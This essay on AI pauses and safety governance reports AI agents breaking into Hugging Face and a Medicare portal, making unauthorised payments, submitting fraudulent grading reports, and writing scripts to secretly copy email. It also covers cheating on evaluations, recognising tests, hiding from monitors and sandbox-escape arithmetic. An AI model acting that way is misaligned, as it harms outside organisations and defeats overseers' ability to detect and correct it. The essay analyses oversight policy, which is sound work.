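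A low success rate is less reassuring when there are many copies of the system. If 700 agents each made one independent attempt, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 50%. The true chance would be lower because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. But if one agent did succeed, almost 700 others would have failed, and each failure would give somebody a chance to notice and intervene. Unreliable systems are therefore safer than their best results suggest, but only if people are watching for those failures.

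### How far to trust the results

In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and got three incompatible estimates, depending on how it treated attempts in which the model cheated. METR defines cheating as raising a score by exploiting bugs in the test or using strategies that the task forbids. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way.

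| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR trusts |

Going from 11.3 to 270 hours takes more than four and a half doublings, or about 19 months of progress at AISI's rate. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It instead used other test scores, which OpenAI supplied, and the long-term trend to judge that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. METR was probably right. But it relied on the trend continuing, and an early-warning test is meant to detect when a trend has broken.

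The tests also have too few difficult tasks to measure the most capable models. METR wrote in May 2026 that its results become unreliable above 16 hours. AISI's longest cyber task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six of its tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even with a deliberately low limit on how much text it could process. Without that limit, models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. If a model already passes every task, the test cannot show how much more capable its successor is.

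A longer test would fix that problem, but it would not stop models from recognising tests, which they increasingly do. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that studies deception by AI, described this *evaluation awareness* in an experimental training run at OpenAI. During the run, the model went from mentioning in its written reasoning that it might be taking a test 2% of the time to mentioning it 20.6% of the time. The true figure may be higher, because a model could recognise a test without writing it down. But a model that recognises a test may not behave differently because of it, and the figures come from one run.

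Suppose a dangerous model fails a safety test 80% of the time when it does not recognise the test, and always passes when it does. Auditors would catch it about 78% of the time if it recognised 2% of tests, but only about 64% of the time if it recognised 20.6%. Even if developers then eliminated the risk from every system the auditors caught, the share of the original risk remaining would rise from about 22% to 36%. Auditors could make up some of the loss by running more tests if recognition were a matter of chance. If the model recognises tests because they look artificial, repeating them would not help, and auditors would need more realistic ones.

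Some models have also tried to hide their misbehaviour from the people monitoring them. METR still found GPT-5.6 Sol's bad conduct reassuring, because much of it was obvious. OpenAI had caught it, recorded it and told METR about it, so METR thought OpenAI would probably also notice something worse, such as systematic attempts to gain power. METR said it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have become better at avoiding detection. It thought tests before release could not settle this, and that outsiders would need deep access to a company's internal systems.

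If open misbehaviour is a good sign and its absence may be a bad one, a developer can hardly get a reassuring result from testing alone. METR's argument depends on how much of the misbehaviour OpenAI was catching, which that summer's incidents showed.

### Break-ins that OpenAI discovered late

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, while OpenAI was testing their cyber skills. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) gives the dates from OpenAI's investigation. The main attack began on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's own data. An internal alarm went off at OpenAI on 19 July, staff found evidence on 20 July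 that their own agents were responsible, and the company said so publicly on 21 July.

Hugging Face noticed the attack first, and OpenAI took a week after it ended to learn that its own agents were responsible. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports OpenAI's finding that the behaviour behind the break-in had appeared in its research environment more than two months earlier. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, examined activity from 7 to 13 July and identified 1,200 agents that had exchanged about 70,000 messages through a channel OpenAI had not approved. About 700 of those agents joined the attack. OpenAI admitted that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

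The second case took much longer to come to light. On 18 June, which was already 19 June in Australia, an OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and messages tabled in the Australian parliament:

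- By 12 August OpenAI's security team had documented the incident, after a review of "billions" of training and evaluation runs.
- On 10 September OpenAI emailed a public mailbox for security tip-offs at Services Australia, the agency in charge of Medicare.
- On 11 September, almost 36 hours after the email arrived, the agency's staff saw it.
- On 15 September they confirmed the weakness in the portal.
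- Nine days after the email, the prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute learned what had happened.

OpenAI therefore took up to eight weeks to find the incident, then another four to report it. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the agent obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no sign that the agent had seen patient records. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor". The government still set up a taskforce to review how it handles such cases, and the breach strengthened its case for an AI safety law in 2027.

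OpenAI has since started a public list of such cases. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, counted 19 by mid-October, most of them from May or June. OpenAI had taken months to discover or disclose most of these. In one, an internal model downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data from a government website that had blocked it. In another, on 26 June, a model from the GPT-5.6 Sol family made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it. OpenAI discovered the payment in September.

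METR had published its reassuring assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol the same day, 26 June. It had praised OpenAI for monitoring the models its staff used internally. Most of the missed incidents seem to have happened in training and testing, which OpenAI was watching less closely, so the mistake is understandable. It still weakens METR's inference a good deal, because OpenAI could hardly count on noticing a subtle attempt to gain power if it took more than two months to notice a stolen payment.

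Hindustan Times' *'Significant loss of control'* lists four incidents that Anthropic disclosed between July and September. All of them happened during tests that the company had mistakenly connected to the internet. One model read a user's personal information, and another downloaded a real business's user data and deleted some of its records.

Late discovery can also make the next model worse. In reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour, an automated grader often decides whether the model has succeeded. In the hospital-data case, the grader marked some of the model's answers correct. Forlini quotes Bengio's explanation that when the grader misses a case of cheating, it "pays out anyway", and the model becomes more likely to cheat again.

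### Survivable warnings or late discoveries

Gradualists can fairly cite these incidents as evidence for their view. AI systems misbehaved, did limited damage and gave their developers a great deal to study. METR received about 1,300 transcripts of the Hugging Face agents' activity, including their written reasoning, far more evidence than investigators have after most security breaches. OpenAI says it has extended its monitoring to all training and evaluation traffic and blocked models from the live internet during both. Testing had also given some warning. AISI reported in May that the best models could complete a long simulated attack on a network, and two months later OpenAI's agents carried out a real one.

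That last point also supports the other side. The tests had shown roughly what such models could do, but not that these agents would do it or that nobody at OpenAI would notice. People who fear a sudden takeover can point out that every alarm was raised after the event, and that the most important one was raised at the victim's company. The attack also happened during a test, and one LessWrong commenter had predicted in 2023 that a dangerous system would act at that stage.

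The disagreement comes down to two lengths of time. Let D be the time people take to notice a misbehaving system and stop it, and let T be the time the system needs to reach a position where nobody can stop it. People can learn from a failure only if

D < T.

In 2026 D ranged from about a week to several months, which was short enough only because T was very long. As far as anyone knows, none of these agents could have kept itself running indefinitely against a determined effort to shut it down. A more capable system would need less time. Kinniment and colleagues warned that once a system can spread unaided, people have to consider what thousands or millions of copies might do over years. Gradualists expect each incident to shorten D faster than progress shortens T. Their opponents expect T to fall sharply once a system is capable enough, perhaps between one test and the next, and a capable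 system trying to win would wait until then to act.

Surviving the incidents so far does not settle this, because people can only study incidents they survive. The sample is also small. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* describes a list of 59 publicly reported incidents compiled by Manifold Security, a company that sells protection against them. If each had carried a 5% chance of catastrophe, there would still have been about a 5% chance of seeing none. Nobody thinks the real risk was anywhere near that high, but the record alone cannot show that it was low. The record also covers only systems too weak to do much worse.

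Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, argued in 2023 for pauses triggered by tests. According to Hindustan Times, he puts the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10% and has written that Anthropic does not yet have a plan to align superintelligence. Someone can consider a gradual approach the best one available without thinking it is going well.

The gradualist view would gain support if D kept falling, if developers began to discover incidents before their victims did, and if a fix for one model still worked on a stronger model in situations nobody had trained it for. It would lose support if a model passed its tests and then did serious harm using an ability the testers thought it lacked. Developers could also check how well their tests work without waiting for an accident. A company could secretly train a harmless but hidden ability into some of its models and ask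 outside auditors to find them. If the auditors found 19 out of 20, Christiano's 90% would look realistic, at least for models no better at hiding than these. If they found only 8, a clean result should not be enough to end a pause.

### Evidence since October 2026

OpenAI's more recent disclosures suggest that it has become quicker at finding problems. According to Forlini's October article, an AI model that OpenAI used as a grader tried to submit fraudulent reports on an evaluation on 6 October. The case was public within ten days. On 18 November, according to Hindustan Times, OpenAI disclosed that a few weeks earlier an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The agent never ran the scripts.

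| Incident | When it happened | When OpenAI knew | Longest possible delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August | About eight weeks |
| Cryptocurrency payment | 26 June | September | About three months |
| Hugging Face | Peak 11 to 13 July | 20 July | Nine days from the start of the peak |
| Fraudulent grading reports | 6 October | By 16 October | Ten days |
| Email-copying scripts | A few weeks before 18 November | By 18 November | A few weeks |

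The email case is the most encouraging, since no harm followed, though that may be because the agent itself did not act. OpenAI suspected that the behaviour came from training meant to make models resist malicious instructions hidden in the material they read. If so, a safety measure produced a new kind of misbehaviour, contrary to the hope that each fix simply makes the next model safer.

Part of the apparent improvement in speed also arises because recent incidents are listed only if they were found quickly. OpenAI's mid-October list could include an incident from 6 October only if OpenAI had found it within ten days. An incident from the same day that takes three months to discover would be missing. In early July, the same list would have made June look like a good month, because OpenAI had not yet found the Medicare breach or the stolen payment. Manifold's figures have the same flaw,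 since its median time from an agent's first harmful action to disclosure was 70 days, but its list closed on 30 October and leaves out incidents that companies had not yet reported.

To compare months fairly, each month's incidents need the same amount of time to surface. OpenAI didn't find some of June's incidents until September, so the October figure won't be comparable until January 2027. Even then, it will cover only what OpenAI chooses to publish. Manifold also found that fewer than a quarter of the disclosures on its list fully explained the cause.

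## How long shared and audited safety rules take to build

A test that reveals a dangerous system helps only if somebody has decided what its developer must do next. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) allowed six months for laboratories and outside experts to write those rules, and cited earlier halts in science as precedents. A footnote to its letter lists human cloning, changes to genes that children inherit, gain-of-function research and eugenics, and FLI's FAQ adds recombinant DNA. Scientists and officials wrote detailed safety rules for recombinant DNA and gain-of-function research while some of the work was on hold, so those two cases show how long such rules can take to write.

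### Recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA is made by joining DNA from different organisms. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, planned to put genes from SV40, a virus that can cause tumours, into E. coli, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, who taught a course she attended that summer, told Berg that the experiment could spread a cancer-causing gene among people. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) describes how Mertz gave up the experiment. In January 1973 Berg organised a first conference on laboratory hazards.

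On 26 July 1974 Berg and other leading biologists published a letter in Science asking researchers everywhere to postpone certain experiments. Unlike FLI's letter, theirs also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of this research in the United States, to appoint a committee to write guidelines, and called for an international meeting early the next year to discuss the hazards. NIH set up the committee that October. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, researchers observed the halt universally.

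The meeting brought about 150 people, most of them scientists, to the Asilomar conference centre in California in the last week of February 1975, seven months after the letter. They had little data on the risks and did not all agree, but concluded that research should resume under strict precautions, with the most dangerous experiments still off limits. NIH's committee met for the first time as the conference ended and recommended using the Asilomar rules until it could write more specific ones.

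The specific rules took another 16 months. A subcommittee wrote a draft, and the full committee revised it in July 1975. Many people wrote in to complain, mostly that the draft was too lax. A new subcommittee rewrote it, and in December the committee compared the three versions and voted on them item by item. NIH issued the guidelines in July 1976, about 23 months after the call for a halt.

Asilomar is the best evidence that FLI's timetable was realistic, because scientists had rules good enough to resume work after only seven months. But they had discussed the hazard for three years before they paused, and they paused very little. *Trust in Science*, which compares the episode with the debate over gene editing, explains that the 1974 letter covered two types of experiment, those involving genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance and those involving DNA from viruses that infect animals.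 Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, acknowledge that the organisers deliberately left ethical and legal questions off the agenda, partly for lack of time. The four-day meeting would not have been long enough to address the concerns in FLI's letter, which included propaganda, lost jobs and the loss of control over civilisation.

The hazard was also easier to contain than AI. NIH graded laboratories from P1, which meant ordinary good practice, to P4, which required airlocks and showers on the way out. It also graded the bacteria, and at the middle level researchers had to use a strain so weakened that only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. If someone spilled a flask containing 100 billion of them, about 1,000 would survive. Nobody can give a comparable figure for an AI system that escapes from a test. A weakened bacterium could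 still copy genes, whereas an AI system too weak to cause harm is also much less useful.

NIH could enforce its guidelines by withholding money, so it mattered little that none of the laws proposed in the 1970s passed. The leading AI companies get their money from investors and customers, so a funding agency can't control them that way. Recombinant DNA also became harder to control once it was worth money. Stanford filed a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the halt, and the biotechnology company Genentech was founded in 1976. Yi notes that researchers at the University of California, San Francisco broke the new rules during the race to clone the insulin gene, and sees little evidence that anyone effectively regulated the technology in such races.

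The experiments proved much safer than people had feared. By 1995, according to Berg and Singer, scientists had done millions of them with no documented harm to public health, most were no longer regulated, and some high schools taught them. Berg and Singer had helped organise Asilomar and had reason to be proud of it, but they make a good case for rules that start strict and loosen as evidence comes in. That approach does little harm when the first rules are too strict, but Asilomar offers little evidence about what happens when they are too lax and the hazard turns out to be real.

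### Gain-of-function research

In 2011 two teams of scientists made H5N1 bird flu able to spread through the air between ferrets. The virus had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it. Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, describes what followed. In January 2012 the researchers and their colleagues agreed to stop such work for 60 days to allow time for discussion. They ended the halt a year later, and in February 2013 the US health department issued its first rules for funding the research.

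In 2014 American government laboratories reported several accidents, including the discovery of forgotten vials of smallpox virus and a shipment of live anthrax that staff had meant to inactivate. On 17 October the government stopped funding research that could be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or easier to spread in mammals. The pause was to last until the government adopted a new policy, and ending it did not require a demonstration that the research was safe.

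NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) ended it on 19 December 2017, after 38 months.

| Stage | Finished | Months taken |
|---|---|---|
| Two public symposia, a risk-benefit analysis and expert recommendations | May 2016 | 19 |
| White House guidance for all government departments | January 2017 | 8 |
| The health department's own rules | December 2017 | 11 |

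This should have been an easy case, because the government controlled the funding, only a few laboratories did the work, and the 2013 rules supplied the structure and many of the principles of the new ones. Officials still needed more than three years. The pause was also incomplete. Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research* reports that NIH's director, Francis Collins, said the agency had continued to assess and fund some gain-of-function experiments throughout.

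The experts did make one improvement that AI regulators could borrow. Earlier rules had named particular viruses. The new ones covered any research that officials could reasonably expect to produce a pathogen both highly contagious and highly dangerous to people, whatever the research started from. Some scientists objected that nobody can know the result of an experiment in advance. Epstein replies that it makes no sense to finish an experiment to learn whether it should have been done. The same reasoning applies to FLI's proposal for a risk assessment before each large training run, because a developer can be required to state what it expects a new model to do even though it cannot know exactly.

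In the seven years after 2017, the health department reviewed only four proposals under the new rules. It approved two with changes, funded only the safer parts of another, and rejected one. Yet in a survey of biosafety professionals, 63 of 361 said their institutions did research that might create such pathogens. Some of them may have misunderstood the definition or worked at the same institution. If not, most of this research was not being reviewed. The rules also covered only government-funded work, and extending them to private laboratories would require a law or new regulations. An American AI policy with the same limit would exclude almost every leading developer.

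Epstein also criticises the government's 2024 version. Earlier versions had barred scientists from building a pathogen unless it could plausibly cause a pandemic on its own. The new one dropped that principle, which was one of the most important parts of a rule that had taken years to write.

### What exists since March 2023

When the six months in the Future of Life Institute's letter ran out, the protocols did not exist. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a signatory, complained in the institute's anniversary statement that "No new laws have passed." After a year, Aguirre could point to an American executive order that directed developers to share safety test results with the government, a declaration by 28 countries at Britain's Bletchley Park summit, and the European Parliament's vote for the AI Act. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, less than 15 months after it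 was issued.

The table compares the main measures since then, and Britain's earlier safety institute, with what FLI asked for. The months run from 22 March 2023, the date of the letter.

| Request | What exists | Date | Months elapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government oversight of capable systems | UK AI Safety Institute, followed by similar bodies in other countries | November 2023 | 7 |
| Shared safety protocols | Commitments that leading developers made at the Seoul summit | May 2024 | 14 |
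| Shared safety protocols | EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | July 2025 | 28 |
| Public accountability of developers | California's SB 53 | September 2025 | 30 |
| A regulator with powers | European Commission can fine developers of general-purpose AI | August 2026 | 40 |
| Independent audit | White House accord | September 2026 | 42 |
| Liability for harm | US task force to consider how existing liability laws apply | October 2026 | 42 |
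| Independent audit | Annual audits under Illinois SB 315 | From 2028 | At least 57 |

FLI wanted enforceable protocols that all laboratories shared and outsiders audited. The rules and promises in the table meet these criteria to varying degrees.

| Measure | Shared | Binding | Independently audited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety institutes | No common rules for developers | No | Government staff test some models |
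| Seoul commitments | Common promises, but each company writes its own rules | No | No |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, among companies that sign | Signing is voluntary, but the law behind the code is binding | Partly, through outside evaluators |
| California SB 53 | Common duties, but each company writes its own rules | Yes | No |
| White House accord | Common promises, but each company sets its own standards | No | Yes, by auditors the companies hire |
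| Illinois SB 315 | Common duties | Yes, once in force | Yes, from 2028 |

The safety institutes appeared fastest because a government could create one without anyone else's agreement. Britain's, now called the AI Security Institute, has become good at testing, but it tests the models developers choose to show it and cannot stop a release. At the Seoul summit, the companies promised to publish frameworks defining which risks would be intolerable and what they would do about them. In 2026 Anthropic dropped its own promise to pause, which shows how easily a company can rewrite such a framework.

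The EU code is the closest thing so far to the shared protocols that FLI wanted. Independent experts began drafting it in autumn 2024, with comments from hundreds of companies, researchers and campaign groups. They finished a little over nine months later, about two months past the deadline in the AI Act. The Commission could not issue fines for another year. The AI Act had been under negotiation since 2021, so the experts were filling in the details of a law whose main disputes had already been settled.

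### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on AI safety. It is a single page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) lists its four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models during training and use, for example to make sure they do not break into other computers.
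2. An internal team checks that the monitoring works and fixes any faults.
3. An outside auditor assesses the same controls independently.
4. An independent committee of the board reads the audit reports and makes the company act on them.

The accord covers training, which is an advance on FLI's own certification scheme, under which auditors would have certified a system only before its release. The break-in at Hugging Face happened during a test, so a certificate due at release would have come too late to prevent it. But the accord has no formal means of enforcement. Trump called it "morally binding", and Baker Botts notes that commentators have questioned how strict and clear its controls are.

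CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that officials met the signatories on 3 December to set dates. Each company agreed to form its internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. The companies will also "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the end of January.

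If the companies keep to these dates, they will have gone from a one-page promise to working controls in four months, faster than FLI asked for. They can move this fast because each company writes its own standards, whereas a financial auditor checks a company's accounts against standards that the company did not write. Under the accord, an auditor could therefore report honestly that a developer's controls work as designed even if the design is poor. The auditors are also due a month before the standards, so an auditor who helps write the standards in January will be checking their own advice later in the year.

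The accord doesn't let an auditor keep a system off the market by refusing to certify it, a power the Future of Life Institute wanted auditors to have in 2023. The auditor reports to the company's own board, which can order repairs or decide that a problem is acceptable.

Progress on liability has been even slower. FLI had asked for strict liability for developers of general-purpose AI. On 4 October, Trump created an interagency group, the Super Intelligence Force, whose job includes considering whether existing liability laws can hold AI companies to account. Crowell & Moring reports that the group has 120 days, until early February 2027, to describe the risks and opportunities of AI.

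### What a pause might have changed

The laboratories kept training throughout these years, so the record does not show what they could have done in six months of trying. The months in the table also include long periods when nobody was working on the rule in question. The 57 months for Illinois, for example, overstate how long it will have taken to arrange an audit, because hardly anyone there was working on one in 2023.

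A pause could have sped up the safety protocols by giving the people writing them a reason to finish. The biologists who stopped work in 1974 also organised the meeting that would decide when they could start again, and they had interim rules in seven months. The gain-of-function policy took 38 months, and the officials who wrote it were not waiting to do experiments themselves. In an AI pause, every month of delay would cost the laboratories money, so they would want to finish the protocols quickly. They could also assign their best engineers to the work, since those engineers would have no larger model to train.

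FLI's argument that a halt would keep the rules from going out of date has held up well. A protocol written for GPT-4 would have dealt mostly with what a chatbot might tell its users, but by 2026 the urgent problem was agents that break into other organisations' computers.

But a laboratory that is losing money every day also has a reason to accept weak rules. The Asilomar scientists wanted to get back to work too, and most people who wrote to NIH about its first full draft thought it too lax. Any laxness did no damage because the hazard was small. FLI relied on independent audits to guard against lax protocols, but the auditors and regulators, like the gain-of-function officials, would have had no experiments of their own on hold. A pause would therefore have sped up the laboratories' part of the work much more than the outside checks on it.

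A pause might also have reduced the pressure on governments, which tend to act after something goes wrong, because fewer new systems would have meant fewer frightening incidents. The White House accord came about eleven weeks after Hugging Face announced the break-in, and after three years in which Washington had required very little of AI companies. The loss of that pressure is a weak argument against a pause, though, since the rules are meant to prevent such incidents.

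The Asilomar rules took seven months from the call for a halt, and the EU code took a little over nine from the start of drafting. Both groups had a head start that AI laboratories lacked in March 2023, so six months was optimistic for a first set of protocols but not absurd. Independent audits have taken longer. More than three and a half years after the letter, the first audits under the accord have not yet produced reports, and the annual audits required by Illinois law are more than a year away. A fixed six-month pause would most likely have ended with draft protocols that no outsider had audited.

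### Whether AI can shorten the work

AI systems can now do some of the research, drafting and testing that safety rules require, which might make six months more realistic for a future pause than it was in 2023. How much time they save depends on what is causing the delay. Suppose that writing a rule takes R months of research and drafting and A months of agreement and approval, and that AI makes the research s times faster. The total is then

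T = R/s + A.

In the gain-of-function case, research (R) and the rest of the process (A) each took about 19 months. If AI had made the research ten times faster, the pause would have lasted about 21 months instead of 38. With instant research, it would still have lasted 19. These estimates overstate the time AI could have saved, because the research period included public meetings that people had to attend. AI could have compared NIH's three 1975 drafts within minutes, but the committee members would still have had to decide which they preferred.

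The work could take much longer than six months if the hard part is learning how to make a powerful system safe. Yudkowsky guessed that this could take thirty years or more. Research would have to go ten times faster to finish thirty years of work in three years, and sixty times faster to finish it in six months.

People also have to check the results. Suppose that checking research done by AI takes a fifth as long as it would take people to do the research themselves. If AI works ten times faster than people, thirty years of human work would take three years to produce and six to check, or nine in total if checking starts only after the research is finished. Past a certain point, faster AI hardly helps, because the checking would still take six years.

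AI will probably speed up safety work that is easy to check much more than work that is hard to check. If an AI system designs a test for hidden abilities, researchers can try it on models in which they have planted such abilities. They cannot check in the same way whether a training method will still work on a system far more capable than any they have, and this second kind of work matters most if danger comes suddenly.

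It is also unclear whether AI can be trusted to help write safety rules. Somebody could catch fraudulent reports like those of OpenAI's grading model in October 2026 by comparing them with the work. A subtle error in a safety protocol, accidental or deliberate, would be much harder to find, and the auditors might be using similar models to look for it. Rules written with AI help therefore need more independent checking, which is already the slowest part of the process.

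All this would have made little practical difference to the 2023 pause. The agents that METR built on GPT-4 could finish only its easiest tasks, and laboratories that stopped at GPT-4 would have had no better assistant during the pause. A later pause would start with far more capable AI assistants. That supports the case of the gradualists who wanted to wait, but only if the systems that do the safety research are safe enough to use before the rules are ready.

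## What should end a pause, and what ended the pauses of 2026

If the laboratories had stopped in March 2023 and reached September with draft protocols that no outsider had audited, somebody would have had to decide whether training could restart. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) never settled how that decision would be made. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic halted some of their work after their models had broken into other organisations' computers, and then had to decide when to restart.

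### A date, a test or a demonstration

A pause can end on a set date, when a system passes a test, or when someone has affirmatively shown that the system is safe. The table shows who decides in each case and how much the decision depends on detecting danger.

| What ends the pause | Who decides | What it assumes about detection | If nobody can test for some danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| A date | Whoever sets the date in advance | Tests will catch whatever the new rules miss after the restart | Training restarts |
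| A passed test | Whoever chooses the tests and the pass mark | A dangerous system would fail | Training restarts, because no test has failed |
| A demonstration of safety | Whoever judges the evidence | People can find evidence that a system is safe, which is harder than finding a fault | Training stays paused |

A date is the crudest of these conditions for ending a pause, but a company cannot bring it forward by choosing an easy test. A pause could also combine a date with one of the other conditions, for example by requiring at least six months and then a demonstration of safety, which is one reading of FLI's letter.

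Companies have mostly preferred tests, through if-then commitments like those METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes. The weakness of this approach is that a halt tends to end once the fault that caused it is fixed. In early July 2026 OpenAI's agents overloaded an internal server that stores software. According to OpenAI, its security team opened an incident on 5 July, blocked one known way of gaining extra privileges, removed exposed passwords and rebuilt the server. Cyber evaluations then resumed, and the main attack on Hugging Face began on 8 July.

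A broader test is to replay old failures. Earlier in 2026, before restoring access to an internal model that had misbehaved, OpenAI put it back into some of the same situations with new safeguards on. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and staff judged all the misses to be minor. In one missed case, the model had tried and failed to get into other employees' computing environments without a good reason. Replaying is a fair way to check a repair, but it covers only the failures people have already found.

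### The arithmetic of reasonable doubt

Before anyone can apply FLI's standard of "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", someone has to specify how rare failures must be and how confident people must be that they are that rare. Suppose auditors will accept serious harm in at most one task out of 10,000 and want 95% confidence. They give the system n tasks, and it does nothing harmful.

If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of n clean results in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a clean record would happen only 5% of the time:

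(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

For small p, the left side is close to e^(−pn), and e^(−3) is about 0.05. So pn ≈ 3, which gives

p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 clean trials, the auditors can say the rate is below about 1 in 100, after 3,000 below about 1 in 1,000, and after 30,000 below about 1 in 10,000.

A large laboratory could run 30,000 trials. If one employee spent ten minutes reading the record of each, the work would take 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years. But 95% confidence is a weak version of "beyond a reasonable doubt", because a system that fails on average once in 10,000 tasks would still produce a clean record one time in 20. For 99.9% confidence, the auditors would need about 69,000 clean trials. If the system failed once, they would need about 47,000 trials in total to reach the original 95% limit. If the developer then retrained the system to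 remove that failure, the auditors would have to start the count again, because they would be testing a different system.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports a result of this kind. After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI built tests that tempt a model to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked them in 56% of the tests and GPT-6 Astra never did. That is a big improvement, but by the rule of three, a perfect score over 100 tests would show only that the true rate of attacks is below 3%, and over 1,000 tests that it is below 0.3%. Astra also refused 91.5% of a separate set of disguised requests for help with hacking, and OpenAI relied on other safeguards to stop the rest.

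### Why clean trials can mislead

The calculation assumes that the trials are a random sample of what the system will do later. Suppose that they resemble 95% of real use, and that in the other 5% the system fails once in 100 tasks. The overall failure rate is then

0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005,

or 1 in 2,000, which is five times the limit. More trials of the familiar kind would never reveal it. Repetition causes a similar problem. If the 30,000 trials are really 300 situations with 100 attempts at each, the auditors know a lot about those 300 situations, but they can say only that fewer than about 1 in 100 situations of this general sort reliably cause a failure.

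Evaluation awareness damages the sample in a different way. If a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, only the trials it doesn't recognise are informative. If it recognises 20.6% of trials, the figure from OpenAI's experimental run in 2025, about 23,800 of the 30,000 still count, and the upper limit on the misbehaviour rate rises only from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 7,900. If it recognises 99%, only 300 count and the limit is 1 in 100. If it recognises all of them, the clean record is uninformative. Recognising a modest share of trials would therefore do little damage if it happened at random. It probably doesn't, because the trials that matter most, those that offer an unusually tempting chance to misbehave, are also unusually easy to recognise.

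The worst difficulty is a failure that people cannot undo. With a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, the chance of at least one failure in 10,000 uses is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^10,000 ≈ 63%.

A company can recover from wrongly refunding a customer. If one failure could permanently end human control, keeping the chance of it below 1% over a million uses would require a failure rate below 1 in 100 million. Showing that by testing would take 300 million clean trials. Each trial would also be a use of the system, so if the tests were realistic enough to count, one of them could cause the failure that the auditors wanted to rule out. This is a statistical version of Yudkowsky's "first critical try". No amount of sampling can show that a system is safe in this sense, so the case for safety has to rest on how the system works and what surrounds it.

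### What a safety case adds

A *safety case* is an argument of that kind. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and notes that safety-critical industries have long used such arguments. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to development as well as deployment, and takes "safe enough" to mean that the system poses no unacceptable risk. Both definitions are closer to the OECD's "unreasonable safety risk" than to FLI's "beyond a reasonable doubt", but a safety case, like FLI's standard, puts the burden of proof on the developer.

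The practical gain is that a developer can test the parts of an argument separately. Imagine a case for continuing a training run that rests on three claims:

- the model tries to break out in at most 1 run out of 100;
- the sandbox, the isolated environment where the model works, fails in at most 1 attempt out of 100;
- the monitors miss at most 1 escape out of 10.

Multiplying the probabilities in the three claims gives at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of an unnoticed escape per run. Showing that directly would take about 300,000 clean runs. Supporting the three claims separately would take roughly 300, 300 and 30 clean trials, or 630 in total.

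The saving depends on the three barriers failing independently, which a developer has to argue for rather than assume. If the weakness that lets an agent out of the sandbox also hides it from the monitors, the figure becomes 1 in 10,000. This is a realistic worry. METR and Redwood Research found several new weaknesses in a 2026 trial review of OpenAI's internal systems, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that agents could have used one of them to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored.

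OpenAI adopted the idea, with reservations, on 28 September 2026. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally the documents would amount to safety cases, but OpenAI called these an "aspirational north star". It doubted that they could be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings new complexity. Aircraft engineers understand how metal bends better than anyone understands how a model's goals change as it improves.

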